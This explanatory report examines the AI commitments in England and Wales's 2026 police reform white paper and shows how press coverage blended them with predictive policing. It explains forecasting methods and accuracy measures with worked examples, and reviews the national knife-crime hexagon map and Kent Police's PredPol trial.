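# Predictive policing, AI video search and AI assistants in the 2026 police reform white paper for England and Wales

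## What did the Home Office say it was exploring in January 2026?

Police forces in England and Wales already use artificial intelligence for many tasks, including transcribing interviews and spotting wanted people's faces in crowds. Three other uses were in the news at the start of 2026. *Predictive policing* uses statistics or machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) to estimate from past records where crime will happen or who will commit or suffer it. *AI video search* finds people, vehicles or events in recorded footage from a description or an example image. An *AI assistant* uses a language model, the technology behind ChatGPT, to answer an officer's questions, summarise records or draft documents.

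Predictive policing can be *place-based*, which maps areas with a raised chance of crime, or *person-based*, which scores or ranks named people. Errors in the maps send patrols to the wrong street, and errors in the scores can send officers to the wrong person's home. In *Demand Limits on Police AI*, the civil liberties group Liberty objects to both forms and to software that predicts who the victims might be.

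In mid-January 2026, several news outlets described predictive policing, AI video search and AI assistants as plans of the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. On 26 January, the Home Office published *From local to national* (2026), a white paper, which is a formal statement of government policy that often precedes new laws. Its AI commitments, between paragraphs 281 and 317, cover video analysis and a good deal of paperwork, but not predicting who will commit a crime. That idea came from an interview that Sir Andy Marsh, chief executive of the College of Policing, had given to The Telegraph a few days earlier, and reporters combined it with the Home Office's plans.

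### 43 forces, 43 buyers

England and Wales have 43 local police forces. Warwickshire had 1,141 officers in March 2025 and Greater Manchester had 8,156, and London's Metropolitan Police is far larger than either. A chief constable (in London, a commissioner) runs each force, and ministers are not allowed to tell them how to conduct an operation. Each force also makes its own decisions about technology, so one may have live facial recognition while its neighbour uses ageing databases that cannot exchange records with other forces' databases. The Home Office considers this one of the main problems with the present system. Its white paper applies only to England and Wales because policing is devolved in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

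According to the UK government's June factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), chief officers have so far mainly paid for police AI from their core funding and answered for it to their elected police and crime commissioners. The Home Office added a little over £50 million in grants across 2024-25 and 2025-26.

Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood plans to create fewer, larger forces and a new National Police Service with the power to set mandatory technology standards. According to *Policing White Paper* (2026), a commentary by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the former Metropolitan Police commissioner Lord Hogan-Howe will work out the new boundaries. But the Home Office expects to finish the mergers only by the end of the next parliament, and the National Police Service does not exist yet. For now, a Home Office promise about police AI is mostly an offer of money, testing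 and advice, which a chief constable can decline.

### What the white paper commits to

The central promise is £115 million over three years to develop, test and roll out AI and automation across all 43 forces. A new National Centre for AI in Policing leads the work. The Home Office wrote its name as "Police.AI" in January and launched it as PoliceAI in June. The white paper gives the centre a first-year list of administrative burdens to work on:

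- disclosure, the duty to hand the defence any relevant material the police hold
- analysis of CCTV footage
- production of case files
- recording and classifying crimes
- translating and transcribing documents

Outside the centre, the Home Office will keep paying for software that blurs or cuts sensitive details from video before it goes to prosecutors, and for robotic process automation, which handles repetitive data entry. More than 25 forces had this automation by January. Control rooms are trying out AI that supports call handlers, and a handful of forces have chatbots for non-urgent questions. The Home Office also promised 40 more vans with live facial recognition cameras, which compare passing faces with a list of wanted people.

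The Home Office described two of the three uses in the news, under plainer names. Video search falls under "analysis of CCTV footage", and a tool that helps to build a case file is a kind of AI assistant. The Home Office did not mention an assistant that advises an officer at the scene of a crime.

In 2025 the UK government's *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike* announced an interactive map, due by 2030, of where crime is most likely to happen. The white paper appears to describe the same project in more modest terms, as an "integrated crime mapping system" that will show crime trends. It will start with knife crime and may later draw on health and education data. The Home Office did not specify in January whether the system will forecast crime as well as show where it has happened.

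The word "predict", in any form, appears only once in the white paper, far from the AI commitments. In paragraph 253, the Home Office argues for hiring more civilian specialists and says officers should work with crime analysts "to use data that predicts hotspots and prevents crime before it ...". This endorses place-based prediction as something analysts do, but the Home Office gives no budget, tool or date for it.

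A passage in the executive summary comes closer to person-based prediction. The Home Office writes that modern technology can link data sources and analyse them in seconds, "spotting patterns of offending and dangerous behaviour", and promises that every area will benefit. This could describe a plan to score people, or software that pulls together records a detective would otherwise look up one by one. The second reading fits better with the measures set out later in the document, which concern shared data standards and a national data integration service. Shared data still matters for prediction, because any model that ranks people across force boundaries needs records from both sides. Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026) reported in July that the plans would bring a huge increase in sharing between forces, along with AI analysis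 tools under development with the American data company Palantir.

The white paper also describes panels that identify children at risk of being drawn into crime and refer them to support services. By November 2025, 53 of these panels were running. The paper does not mention an algorithm for them, and it does not mention a list of dangerous men anywhere.

Ministers kept to modest examples when Parliament asked how police use AI. During a January debate on the Crime and Policing Bill, Lord Katz promised to tell a fellow peer how police currently use it. His letter of 4 February, *Crime and Policing Bill* (Katz, 2026), took its examples from the white paper, starting with automated transcription.

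### The Marsh interview and the headlines

The College of Policing, a professional body, writes guidance and training standards for police forces. It does not make government policy and cannot order a chief constable to buy anything. So when its chief executive talks about what police might do with AI, he is describing what the profession is trying out and what he would like to see.

The most detailed account of the interview outside The Telegraph is McCaffrey's (2026) *Police chiefs could trial 'Minority Report policing' to identify and catch criminals*, written for GB News on 19 January. Marsh named predictive analytics as one of three major uses. His example was a person-based scheme called V1000, under which forces would use AI to identify the 1,000 men who pose the highest risk to women and girls in England and Wales, building on a shorter list that the Metropolitan Police already keeps.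 He said he wanted to "take the battle to those individuals". The example for assistants was Greater Manchester, where officers at domestic violence calls were testing software that gives them criminal law and guidance on the spot and helps them prepare suspect interviews. The third use was a video search system that had reportedly found suspects in CCTV and doorbell footage 60 per cent faster than earlier methods. Marsh expected the lower cost to make such searches worthwhile in more cases.

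These items were at different stages. Officers in Greater Manchester were using the assistants, and two forces were testing the video search, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. V1000 was a proposal, and McCaffrey reports no budget or start date for it. They were among many innovative practices across policing. Marsh put the total at about 1,400, roughly 100 of them involving AI, and described the College's job as testing them rigorously and spreading the ones that work.

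That testing was at an early stage too. The College of Policing's *Review and process evaluation of AI digital investigation tools* began in January 2026 and was due to finish in April. Its stated aim was to document what the tools are for, what they do and what outcomes their users intend. Documenting this is useful groundwork, but it doesn't measure how many suspects a tool misses.

The press then linked the interview to the coming white paper. McCaffrey's article opened by saying police would stop criminals before they offend "under sweeping reforms" that Mahmood was about to unveil. On 21 January, The Spectator's *The police won't be allowed to use AI to solve crimes* (2026) went further, saying the Labour government had decided its best bet was to catch criminals before they strike, and citing V1000 as evidence. Biometric Update named the Home Office in its headline and listed Marsh's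 three uses in its first sentence. All three pieces appeared before the white paper was published.

A remark by Mahmood was misreported in the same way. She told Tony Blair in December 2025 that she wanted technology to achieve what Jeremy Bentham attempted with the Panopticon, his design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate unseen, so that "the eyes of the state can be on you at all times". She was describing her earlier vision, as justice secretary, for the part of the system she ran then. GB News quoted her words in full but presented them as her aim for policing.

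The reporters' blending of the two was partly understandable, because the government had used the phrase "before they strike" for its crime map, and the map did have £4 million in funding. The blending continued after the white paper was published. In February, RUSI's *Police.AI*, a commentary from the defence and security think tank, described the range of AI solutions in policing as running "from predictive analytics to real-time investigative support". That is a fair description of the market, but the white paper funds real-time investigative support and does not explicitly fund predictive analytics.

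### The money and the six million hours

Reports of the white paper gave two different totals, £140 million and £115 million. Horton (2026), in *Government's £140 million investment signals new era of AI-enabled policing*, used the larger one, which combines £115 million for AI and automation with £26 million for a national facial recognition system. The UK government's factsheet gives the sum as £141 million. The headline of Science & Technology in Policing's *New £115m AI centre for policing will help catch more criminals quicker* (2026) assigns the whole £115 million to the centre, PoliceAI. But the UK government disclosed in June, in *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*, that PoliceAI's share is £75 million over three years. The rest pays for the vans, video redaction, process automation and the handling of non-emergency calls.

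Spread evenly, £115 million comes to about £38 million a year. Police forces in England and Wales were due to receive up to £18.3 billion in 2026-27, so the new AI money is around 0.2 per cent of their funding. It could pay for pilots and help with set-up costs, but it would not cover running AI systems in 43 forces indefinitely, and chief constables will have to find most of the continuing cost themselves.

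The Home Office wrote that PoliceAI's first-year projects "will free up 6 million policing hours each year", the equivalent of 3,000 full-time staff. Footnote 76 explains the estimate. Officials calculated the average number of hours saved per pound spent on existing AI pilots and deployments in police forces, then multiplied it by the spending they were announcing. The footnote does not give the average. In it, officials acknowledge that most of the pilots involved redacting and triaging files, that chief constables may use the freed time however they like, and that every force starts from a different position. They ask readers to treat the number as "a rough approximation of magnitude".

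Even that may be too high. The method assumes that each new pound will save as much time as the pounds already spent, including on tasks such as disclosure and translation that are unlike those in most of the pilots. Forces that volunteer for early trials also tend to pick the jobs where software helps most. The conversion into staff is also approximate. Six million hours shared among 3,000 people is 2,000 hours each, but the next footnote uses a working month of 20 shifts of 7.5 hours, or 1,800 hours a year, which would give about 3,300 people. The difference matters little, but neither staff figure is reliable beyond its first digit.

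The estimate for video redaction is better supported. The Home Office compared current practice in several forces with the same work done using better tools and a better process, and found that officers could save up to 60 per cent of the time they spend on redaction. (This figure is separate from the 60 per cent that Marsh quoted for video search.) Nationally, that would release 11,000 officer days a month, or 990,000 hours a year. This roughly matches the one million hours that the UK government cited in June, a figure that depends on all 43 forces adopting the technology.

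Horton and the policing minister, Sarah Jones, both left out footnote 76 when they cited the number. Horton reported "up to six million hours", while Jones, at the June launch, spoke without qualification of freeing up the equivalent of 3,000 extra officers.

### What PoliceAI does

PoliceAI began work in April 2026, and the government formally launched it on 10 June. Its interim director is Alex Murray, who previously led on AI for the National Police Chiefs' Council, the body through which chief constables coordinate. The centre is part of the College of Policing and will move to the National Police Service once that exists. Its director reports to the College's chief executive, Marsh, whose interview started the January headlines. Marsh therefore now oversees the organisation that spends most of the AI money. The Home Office sets the centre's yearly objectives through a grant agreement,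 so adding something like V1000 to them would require both its consent and Marsh's.

The UK government gives the centre three functions. An AI Lab tests commercial and freely available models on British policing tasks, adjusts them where that helps, and runs a closed environment where forces can try a model on data before using it on live cases. A second team helps forces adopt what the Lab has approved, with guidance, joint purchasing and some money for set-up and training. A third team handles strategy and public communication, including a public register of the AI tools in use.

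The factsheet also lists limits on PoliceAI's role. PoliceAI will not sell products or host the models that officers use day to day, and it will build new models from scratch only in exceptional cases. It leaves cyber security checks to another body. Most importantly, it "will not make ethical judgements on whether an AI tool should be used", because that responsibility stays with chief officers. A force therefore does not need PoliceAI's permission to buy crime-prediction software with its own money. PoliceAI might supply evidence that the software works badly, but the chief constable would still decide whether to buy it.

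PoliceAI's first-year priorities are assistants for case files and disclosure, tools that check whether forces have recorded crimes correctly, rapid analysis of CCTV and other digital media, and image classification. It will also explore Copilot, Microsoft's general-purpose assistant, trial transcription and translation, and look at ways to trace stolen tools and shop goods through online sales. Large pilots in up to ten forces will run during 2026-27, and the UK government intends to extend them to every force in 2027. Because at most ten forces will have the main evidence tools for much of the first year, a national saving on the scale of six million hours could not begin before 2027.

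Neither these priorities nor the factsheet's broader list of what the government considers "high potential" uses of police AI includes prediction. The list covers four areas: handling the information in an investigation, including analysing digital evidence and summarising case files; identifying criminal behaviour, suspects and missing people, for example with facial recognition and number-plate readers; running control rooms; and back-office work. The factsheet mentions predictions only in a general definition of AI, as one kind of output an AI system can produce.

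The absence of prediction from the centre's list does not rule it out. The centre's remit includes "preventing and detecting crime", which could cover a forecasting tool, and the crime map belongs to a separate Home Office programme. By early December 2026, no announcement adding prediction to the list had come to light. PoliceAI will choose its next priorities after talks with chief constables, a process it repeats every year.

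### Precision, recall and false positives

At the launch, the UK government cited a kidnapping case as proof of what AI can do. Software had helped to review 800 hours of footage in three hours, and an early guilty plea followed. The example shows that the software was fast, but not how much it missed or how many of the clips it picked out were irrelevant, which are separate errors measured in different ways.

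Suppose a tool flags 100 people as likely to commit a serious assault, and 30 of them go on to commit one. In the whole population the tool searched, 60 people did.

*Precision* is the share of the people, places or clips flagged by a tool that are flagged correctly, here 30 out of 100, or 30 per cent. *Recall* is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 30 out of 60, or 50 per cent. A *false positive* is a person, place or clip that the tool flags wrongly. This tool has produced 70 false positives and missed 30 dangerous people.

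Raising one measure usually lowers the other. If the police doubled the list to 200 names, it might include 45 of the 60, which would raise recall to 75 per cent but lower precision to 22.5 per cent. The number of people wrongly on the list would rise from 70 to 155.

Neither measure is the same as accuracy, the share of all judgements that are right, and accuracy can be very misleading when the thing to be found is rare. Say the original tool had searched 10,000 people:

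| | Commits an assault | Does not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 9,870 | 9,900 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The tool was right about 30 people it flagged and 9,870 it did not flag, which makes it 99 per cent accurate, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99.4 per cent accurate.

An officer can check a clip flagged by video search by watching it. A prediction is harder to check because the police have to wait to see what happens, and they act in the meantime. If they visit a man on the list and he then commits no assault, the visit may have stopped him, or he may never have been going to commit one.

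## How does software predict where crime will happen?

Place-based prediction starts from crimes the police have recorded, each with a type, date and location. The software divides the area into cells, which may be squares, hexagons or census neighbourhoods, and counts the crimes in each. It uses these records to calculate an expected rate for every cell, the number of crimes likely to happen there over the next day, week or month. It then ranks the cells, and the force sends patrols to those at the top.

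The number of cells that count as "the top" usually depends on staffing. A force with enough officers to visit 20 cells in a shift selects the 20 highest-ranked, even if the twentieth is barely riskier than the hundredth.

Crime records are incomplete. Many victims never call the police, and some who do can't say when the crime happened. A family back from a fortnight's holiday knows only that someone broke in while they were away. Patrols also produce records, because officers sometimes find drugs or knives when they search people. This can start a feedback loop.

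### Choosing the cells

Before running any of the methods below, an analyst has to choose the cell size, how many months of past crime to use and how often to redraw the map. University of Leeds researchers Davies, Birks and Smith, whose work is part of the government's national crime map project, compared these options in *What are we measuring?* using three years of violent and sexual offences in West Yorkshire. With smaller cells and shorter histories, crime looked more concentrated, but the hotspots also moved more from one period to the next.

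Police want hotspots that are both concentrated and stable. If half the crime happens in a few cells, patrols can cover much of it by visiting only those cells. But if the worst cells change from month to month, a council that spends a year redesigning an underpass may finish after the problem has moved. The right settings therefore depend on what the police plan to do. Davies and colleagues modelled a map for patrols, which can move at short notice, using six months of crime data and monthly updates. For problem-oriented policing, in which officers and their partners try to find and remove the cause of crime in a place, they used two years of data and yearly updates.

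### Three ways to calculate a rate

The simplest of the three methods is the *kernel density map*, better known as a heat map. The software puts a smooth hill on the map at the location of each crime and adds the hills together. Where crimes are close together, the hills overlap and the total is high. The analyst chooses the width of the hills. Hills 100 metres wide show most burglaries as separate dots, while hills two kilometres wide turn half a city red. Two analysts can therefore draw different hotspots from the same records.

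A kernel density map shows past crime. It works as a forecast only if crime stays in the same places. That is often a fair assumption, because a town centre with many robberies last year probably has the same bars, bus stops and crowds this year.

*Risk terrain models*, which Joel Caplan and Leslie Kennedy developed at Rutgers University in the United States, predict crime from the features of a place. The software measures how close each cell is to features such as pubs, cash machines and derelict buildings, then uses past crimes to estimate how strongly each feature is associated with crime. To use invented numbers, if a nearby pub doubled the expected number of robberies and a nearby cash machine multiplied it by 1.5, a cell near both would have three times the expected number of a cell near neither.

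This method can flag a street with no recorded crime, for example because a pub has just opened there. It can also suggest a remedy, such as better lighting around a cash machine. But its scores hardly change from week to week, so it cannot pick up a sudden run of burglaries. It also relies on the same incomplete records to estimate how much each feature matters.

The third method is the *self-exciting model* used in PredPol, an American product that Kent Police tried. It relies on criminologists' finding, in many cities, that a burglary raises the risk to the same house and its neighbours for some weeks, partly because the burglar comes back. Earthquakes follow a similar pattern, since each one raises the chance of aftershocks nearby. In 2011 the mathematician George Mohler and colleagues adapted a model of aftershocks to burglary in Los Angeles.

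A simple version of the formula is:

λ = μ + Σ K × (½)^(a/H) × (½)^(d/D)

- λ is the expected number of crimes in the cell per day.
- μ is the cell's fixed background rate.
- Σ means that the software works out what follows for each recent crime nearby and adds up the results.
- K is the extra risk from a crime that has just happened in the cell itself.
- a is the age of the crime in days, and H is the number of days in which its effect halves.
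- d is the distance of the crime from the cell, and D is the distance over which its effect halves.

Published versions write the fading differently, usually with the constant e, but the idea is the same. The example below uses invented numbers to compare two cells. The extra risk K is 0.016 burglaries per day, and the effect of a burglary halves every 7 days and every 100 metres.

| Invented example | Cell A | Cell B |
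| --- | --- | --- |
| Background rate | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Recent burglaries | One in the cell, 28 days ago | One in the cell, 7 days ago; one 100 metres away, today |
| Added risk | 0.016 × 1/16 = 0.001 | 0.016 × 1/2 + 0.016 × 1/2 = 0.016 |
| Expected burglaries today | 0.021 | 0.024 |
| Expected burglaries a week later, if there are no more | 0.0205 | 0.016 |

Cell B has less than half the background rate of cell A, but it ranks higher today because of two recent burglaries. A week later, their effect has halved and A ranks higher again. A heat map drawn from a year of crime would probably have ranked A higher throughout.

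The rates are also very low. An expected 0.024 burglaries per day is about one every 42 days, so officers who patrol the higher-ranked cell today will most likely be there on a day with no burglary. Real burglary forecasts have the same problem, because burglary is rare in any area the size of a few streets. The software can rank cells correctly and still send officers on patrols that nearly always fall on days without a burglary.

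The software has to estimate the background rates and how fast the added risk fades from old records, which don't show which burglaries followed from earlier ones. It starts with a guess, uses it to calculate how likely each burglary is to have followed from an earlier one, revises the guess, and repeats this until the estimates barely change. It can get this wrong, because three burglaries on a street in a month might be one burglar returning, in which case the risk will soon fade, or the street might be easy to burgle. Police would want to respond quickly in the first case and change the street in the second.

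Mohler's team later published the simpler model that it used in field trials with police. Unlike the 2011 model, this one counted only earlier crimes inside the same cell, a square about 150 metres across, so its formula did not include distance.

### Scoring a forecast

To test a forecast, an analyst fixes the flagged cells in advance, waits, and counts how many of the new crimes fall inside them. The share that do is the forecast's recall. Recall alone is a poor score, because a force could capture every crime by flagging the whole map. The usual measure is therefore the *prediction accuracy index*, which Spencer Chainey and colleagues at University College London proposed in 2008:

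prediction accuracy index = share of crimes captured ÷ share of area flagged

If a forecast flags 2 per cent of an area and 10 per cent of the crimes happen there, the forecast scores 10 ÷ 2 = 5. The flagged cells have five times as much crime as would be expected in a randomly chosen area of the same size, but 90 per cent of the crimes still happen outside them.

Flagging a smaller area makes it easier to get a high score. A forecast that flags 0.1 per cent of the area and captures 1 per cent of the crimes scores 10, twice the first example's score, but misses 99 per cent of the crimes. Including empty land also raises the score. If half of the area in the first example is uninhabited moorland and the analyst leaves it out, the same flagged cells make up 4 per cent of what remains, and the score drops from 5 to 2.5, although the forecast hasn't changed. For this reason, scores from a rural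 force and a city force are not comparable.

The most useful comparison is between two methods that flag the same amount of the same area in the same weeks. If expensive software scores 5 and a free heat map scores 4.8, the software has added very little. Even a large difference would show only that the software is better at predicting where crime will happen. Testing whether patrols in the flagged cells prevent any crime requires a trial.

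### The promise of a national crime map

On 15 August 2025 the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the Concentrations of Crime Data Challenge, in which the government asked universities, businesses and others to develop a real-time, interactive map of England and Wales. The map should "detect, track and predict" where knife crime is likely to happen and identify early signs of anti-social behaviour. According to the UK government, the developers would look at ways to combine data from police, councils and social services, including criminal records, the locations of past incidents and "behavioural patterns of known offenders". The first £4 million was to pay for prototypes by April 2026, and the full map was to be in operation by 2030.

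The listed data includes information about named people. The output would still be a map, so this is place-based prediction, but a street's score could depend on who lives or spends time there. The Home Office's version in the white paper starts with knife crime and may later add health and education data.

By spring 2026 the Home Office had a working map of past knife crime, which it was giving to police forces. The effort to produce forecast maps was a separate research programme run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's largest public funder of research.

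### The hexagon map: past knife crime

The Home Office's April 2026 plan to halve knife crime within a decade, *Protecting lives, building hope*, describes a map that divides England and Wales into 1.46 million hexagons. Each covers about 0.1 square kilometres, or ten football pitches. Officials placed every knife offence recorded from April 2024 to March 2025 in its hexagon. The map shows past crime, so using it to plan next month's patrols relies on a very simple forecast, that knife crime will stay where it was.

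The map already affects what police do. According to the Home Office's *Knife crime hotspots to see surge in police operations*, published on 9 April, the worst areas will get more patrols, new CCTV cameras, live facial recognition and knife arches, which are walk-through metal detectors. A £26.25 million fund pays for this in 27 force areas. Police Professional's *Forces to be given mapping technology to tackle knife crime hotspots* (2026) reported that, to get the money, forces must agree the target areas with the Home Office and write a plan for each that aims to cut knife crime by at least 33 per cent over two years. The Home Office also wants forces to use stop and search in the hotspots, and will monitor how much they use it. A separate scheme uses local mapping of knife crime to choose about 250 schools for extra support.

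In Brixton, south London, the map highlighted two hexagons with a lot of knife crime. Police and Lambeth Council then worked out that phone robberies were the main cause, and found the junctions where they happened, the places where people hid knives and some of the individuals responsible. The response included youth workers, better CCTV and changes to the hiding places. The software only showed where to look, and people with local knowledge worked out the causes and the response. The Home Office gives no figures for knife crime in Brixton afterwards.

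The Home Office's main statistic, that all recorded knife crime happened in under 2.5 per cent of the hexagons, shows less clustering than it seems to. Police recorded between 50,000 and 55,000 knife offences a year in this period, so even if every offence had happened in a different hexagon, less than 4 per cent of the hexagons would have had one. If the offences had been scattered at random, they would have landed in about 3.5 per cent. Much of the map is also farmland and hills, where knife crime is unlikely anyway.

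Safer Streets, the Leeds team's project blog, says that even random data will look somewhat concentrated on the standard measures. For example, anti-social behaviour in West Yorkshire seemed more concentrated in winter than in summer. The blog calls this pattern an illusion, because having fewer incidents to spread over the same number of cells is enough to make them look more concentrated. The obvious explanation had been that people gather outdoors in more places when it is warm.

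In the same figures, fewer than 36,500 hexagons had any knife crime, an average of roughly one and a half offences each over the year, so many must have had just one. That seems to conflict with the Home Office's claim that nearly all knife crime keeps recurring on the same streets, "over and over again". The often-quoted 90 per cent is the share of knife crime in the 27 force areas as a whole, which include most of the big cities, not the share in the hotspots.

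Some places have far more than their share of offences. The map's darkest colour, which marks hexagons with 45 or more offences, appears in central London. Three hexagons in central Birmingham had 18 or 19 each.

### How much could targeting the hotspots achieve?

Davies and colleagues estimated this with a method called back-casting. They chose hotspots from the earlier years of their data, as an analyst would have done at the time, and then looked at the crimes recorded there in the final year. This is a real test of a forecast because the hexagons are chosen without using the final year's data. Based on earlier research, they assumed that problem-oriented policing cuts crime in a targeted hexagon by 35 per cent.

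With 420 hexagons targeted across the country, the estimated national reductions over 12 months were:

| Crime | Estimated national reduction | Share of the crime in the 420 hexagons, implied by the 35 per cent assumption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knife crime | about 2.5% | about 7% |
| Anti-social behaviour | about 2.5% | about 7% |
| Retail crime | about 6% | about 17% |
| Street crime | about 14% | about 40% |

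The knife crime figures show how misleading the prediction accuracy index can be. The 420 hexagons cover about 0.03 per cent of the map and would capture about 7 per cent of knife crime, which gives a score of around 250 even though they would miss the other 93 per cent.

A 2.5 per cent reduction would still mean more than a thousand fewer knife offences a year, which is worth having. But the government's target is 50 per cent, and each hexagon added would contribute less because it has less crime than the last. Hotspot maps seem much better suited to street crime than to the crime the Home Office chose to start with. The estimate also depends on the 35 per cent assumption, which comes from projects elsewhere whose results may be hard to repeat in hundreds of places at once.

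The researchers tried several ways of dividing the hexagons between forces. Picking the worst hexagons nationally gave the largest reduction, but it would concentrate the work in a few forces and leave other areas with little. So choosing which hexagons to flag is partly a political decision, even when everyone agrees on the forecast.

### Who received the research money?

UKRI awarded the money as research grants. It said in its launch statement, *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?*, that it had commissioned four initial projects to map hotspots, analyse networks of offenders and study how online behaviour affects violence on the street, but it did not name them. Three recipients of money from the challenge have described their work, though their projects may not all be among the original four.

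Safer Streets' *Crime Concentration Explorer* (2025) describes the Leeds team's first tool, a web app that shows how concentrated different crimes are in a police force area. The app describes past crime and uses only public data, which limits it a great deal. The public records give only the month of each crime and a location shifted slightly to protect privacy, and they sort crimes into about a dozen broad categories. There is no category for knife crime, so the app uses possession of weapons as a stand-in. A self-exciting model whose effect halves in a week could not run on monthly data. The team has since built faster software that can sort about 18 million incidents, three years of crime in England and Wales, into hexagons in under ten seconds.

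The University of Bristol leads the second project through REPHRAIN, a national research centre on online harm and privacy, with partners at Bath and Sheffield Hallam. This project does aim to forecast crime. Its researchers want to link online activity to violence against women and girls, anti-social behaviour and knife crime, and to develop "predictive models" for preventing them. The first phase was limited to listing gaps in the data, studying the limits of current prevention work and making prototypes with communities and local police. Some of the work went to smaller teams, with REPHRAIN (2025) offering £100,000 for between three and six projects, to start by 1 December 2025 and finish by 28 February 2026. Three months is long enough to produce a demonstration but far too short to find out whether a crime forecast works.

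Bath's contribution is a data platform that covers every neighbourhood in England, using census areas of roughly 1,000 to 3,000 people. According to the Institute for Digital Security and Behaviour's *Data-driven insights for Safer Streets* (2025), analysts can use it to see whether sexual offences, violence and anti-social behaviour rise or fall with the weather, the kinds of buildings in an area, its social conditions and what people there discuss online. The platform resembles a risk terrain model with more kinds of data. A correlation in past data is a step towards a forecast, but someone has to test it on later crimes before it counts as one.

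The third recipient is Data First, a Ministry of Justice programme that links records from across the justice system and removes the names. ADR UK's *Safer Streets* (2025), a blog post by the Data First team, says the programme will combine these records with education and social care data and map the results to show where offending is concentrated and why. The records go to approved researchers studying the causes of crime, not to patrol officers. Participants at a workshop in October 2025 suggested adding health data in future, so this part of the work, at least, was not yet close to using the health records mentioned in the white paper.

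There appears to be no public account of the project on offender networks. It would be the most sensitive of the themes because it analyses connections between people.

### Where the forecasting map stands in late 2026

The April 2026 deadline for prototypes passed without a public launch of a forecasting map, and UKRI announced a second phase that month. According to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026), phase two "will develop an AI-powered national crime map" detailed enough to show individual streets. It will cover theft, retail crime, anti-social behaviour, knife crime and violence against women and girls. The programme's £50 million covers five research challenges, including the map. The Home Office's provisional figure for mapping is £15 million over three years, to improve the analysis, add new data and make more use of AI.

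Violence against women and girls will be the hardest of these to map. Much of it happens at home, and the Home Office accepts that police records are not a good measure of how many sexual offences take place, because so many victims do not report them. A street-level map of recorded offences would partly show where women are willing to go to the police.

UKRI's *Safer Streets mission*, a progress page last updated on 27 July 2026, still lists the national map as a project to develop with partners by 2030. Its target for trials of the map is a 30 per cent reduction in the crimes they focus on. UKRI spent £3.5 million on 27 projects in 2025-26, some of which were separate research on violence against women and girls. The page describes three finished products: a dashboard about safety in parks, a training simulation on child sexual exploitation and a study of abuse involving chatbots. None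 of them forecasts crime across the country.

By early December 2026, no announcement of which organisation will build the full map had been found, nor had any accuracy score for it. The hexagons police forces are using show where people have already been robbed or stabbed.

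## What happened when British forces tried crime-prediction maps?

In July 2010, The Observer reported that two British police forces were trying CRUSH, a system for forecasting where crimes would happen. IBM had developed it with the police and the university in Memphis, Tennessee. No results from those trials are known, so the British record effectively starts with Kent Police, which used PredPol from December 2012 to March 2018.

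The Metropolitan Police, Essex and Greater Manchester forces tried forecasting maps in the same years. Together they gathered a fair amount of evidence on whether crimes happened in the places the maps flagged, but very little on whether patrolling those places prevented crime, which was the reason for buying the maps.

### Kent Police and PredPol

Kent began with a four-month trial in the north of the county. According to Statewatch's *UK* (2013), the trial cost £125,000, and Gravesham's councillors learned of it about a month after it started. One worried that rural areas would lose their police cover and another that the software would lead to job losses, though some thought it a good way to use limited resources.

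PredPol used a self-exciting model, which raises a place's score for a while after each crime there, to rank boxes about 150 metres across. Officers received the list on their phones, tablets and computers. The Independent followed a sergeant whose screen showed the 20 places where crime was most likely that day. The sergeant called on a man because his road was in one of them.

Street violence fell by 6 per cent during the trial, and Kent extended the software to the whole county in April 2013. A fall of that size over four months is weak evidence that the software worked unless it is compared with a similar area that did not use it, and accounts of the trial mention no such comparison. Officers seem to have been more impressed by a single night in Medway. KentOnline reported that a sergeant told his constables to drive to the boxes even where they knew of no crime problem, and that they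 found a mother and child who had both been sexually assaulted, and they arrested a suspect nearby. The arrest was important, but a force that checks many boxes every day will sometimes find a serious crime by chance.

Kent also advertised the software with days of action. *Predictive technology gives Kent Police visible presence in community policing* (Jacques, 2013) reports almost 20 arrests on one of these days, for offences including assault and carrying a knife. Another, in December 2014, led to nine arrests, including that of a man found in Maidstone High Street who was wanted for breaching the terms of his release. Putting many officers on the streets at once produces arrests even without a forecast.

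Results from everyday use were less encouraging. Recorded crime in Kent rose in the first year, according to the BBC's *Kent crime up despite new 'predictive policing' tool*, and the force said some officers did not understand the software while others had no time to use it properly. As with the 6 per cent fall, the rise doesn't show whether the software worked.

Kent Police reviewed the system in 2014 and found a hit rate (normally another name for recall) of 11 per cent. The force calculated that this was ten times better than random patrolling and more than twice as good as boxes that staff had drawn from intelligence. But officers had visited only 25 per cent of the boxes. Nobody had properly explained to them how the software worked or why it sent them to particular streets, and most ignored it.

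These figures help to explain why Kent could not show a fall in crime. If the visited boxes were typical, they contained a quarter of the 11 per cent, or less than 3 per cent of the crimes the software was trying to forecast. Even if every visit had prevented every crime in the box for the whole shift, the county's total would have fallen by less than 3 per cent, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. Officers may have favoured the busier boxes, which would make the share somewhat higher. The visits were also short. In *Evaluation of the MPS Predictive Policing Trial*, Bryant, Azhar and colleagues (2015) calculated from Kent's records that police spent an average of 30 minutes in a box during a 12-hour shift.

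By 2018 Kent Police was paying about £100,000 a year for PredPol. It reviewed the system's cost and effectiveness and did not renew the contract. In the BBC's *Kent Police stop using crime predicting software*, Superintendent John Phillips said PredPol had a good record of predicting where crimes were likely, but it was harder to show that the force had used those predictions to reduce crime. He also told Times Local News' *Police drop computer programme that showed where to send patrols* that the force had a new policing model centred on victims and witnesses. The local Police Federation, which represents officers, still thought the software was useful but said officers had less time for it as crime rose and resources shrank.

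PredPol's chief executive called Kent a "customer on pause". The company later changed its name to Geolitica and was due to close at the end of 2023.

### The field trials in Kent and Los Angeles

Kent also took part in the best-known scientific test of PredPol's method. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared the software's accuracy with that of crime analysts in Kent and Los Angeles, but tested its effect on crime only in Los Angeles.

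Five of the seven authors had ties to PredPol, two as co-founders and three on its advisory board. The other two worked for the Los Angeles and Kent police, so every author was connected to either the seller or a customer. These connections don't make the results wrong, and the paper discloses the PredPol ties.

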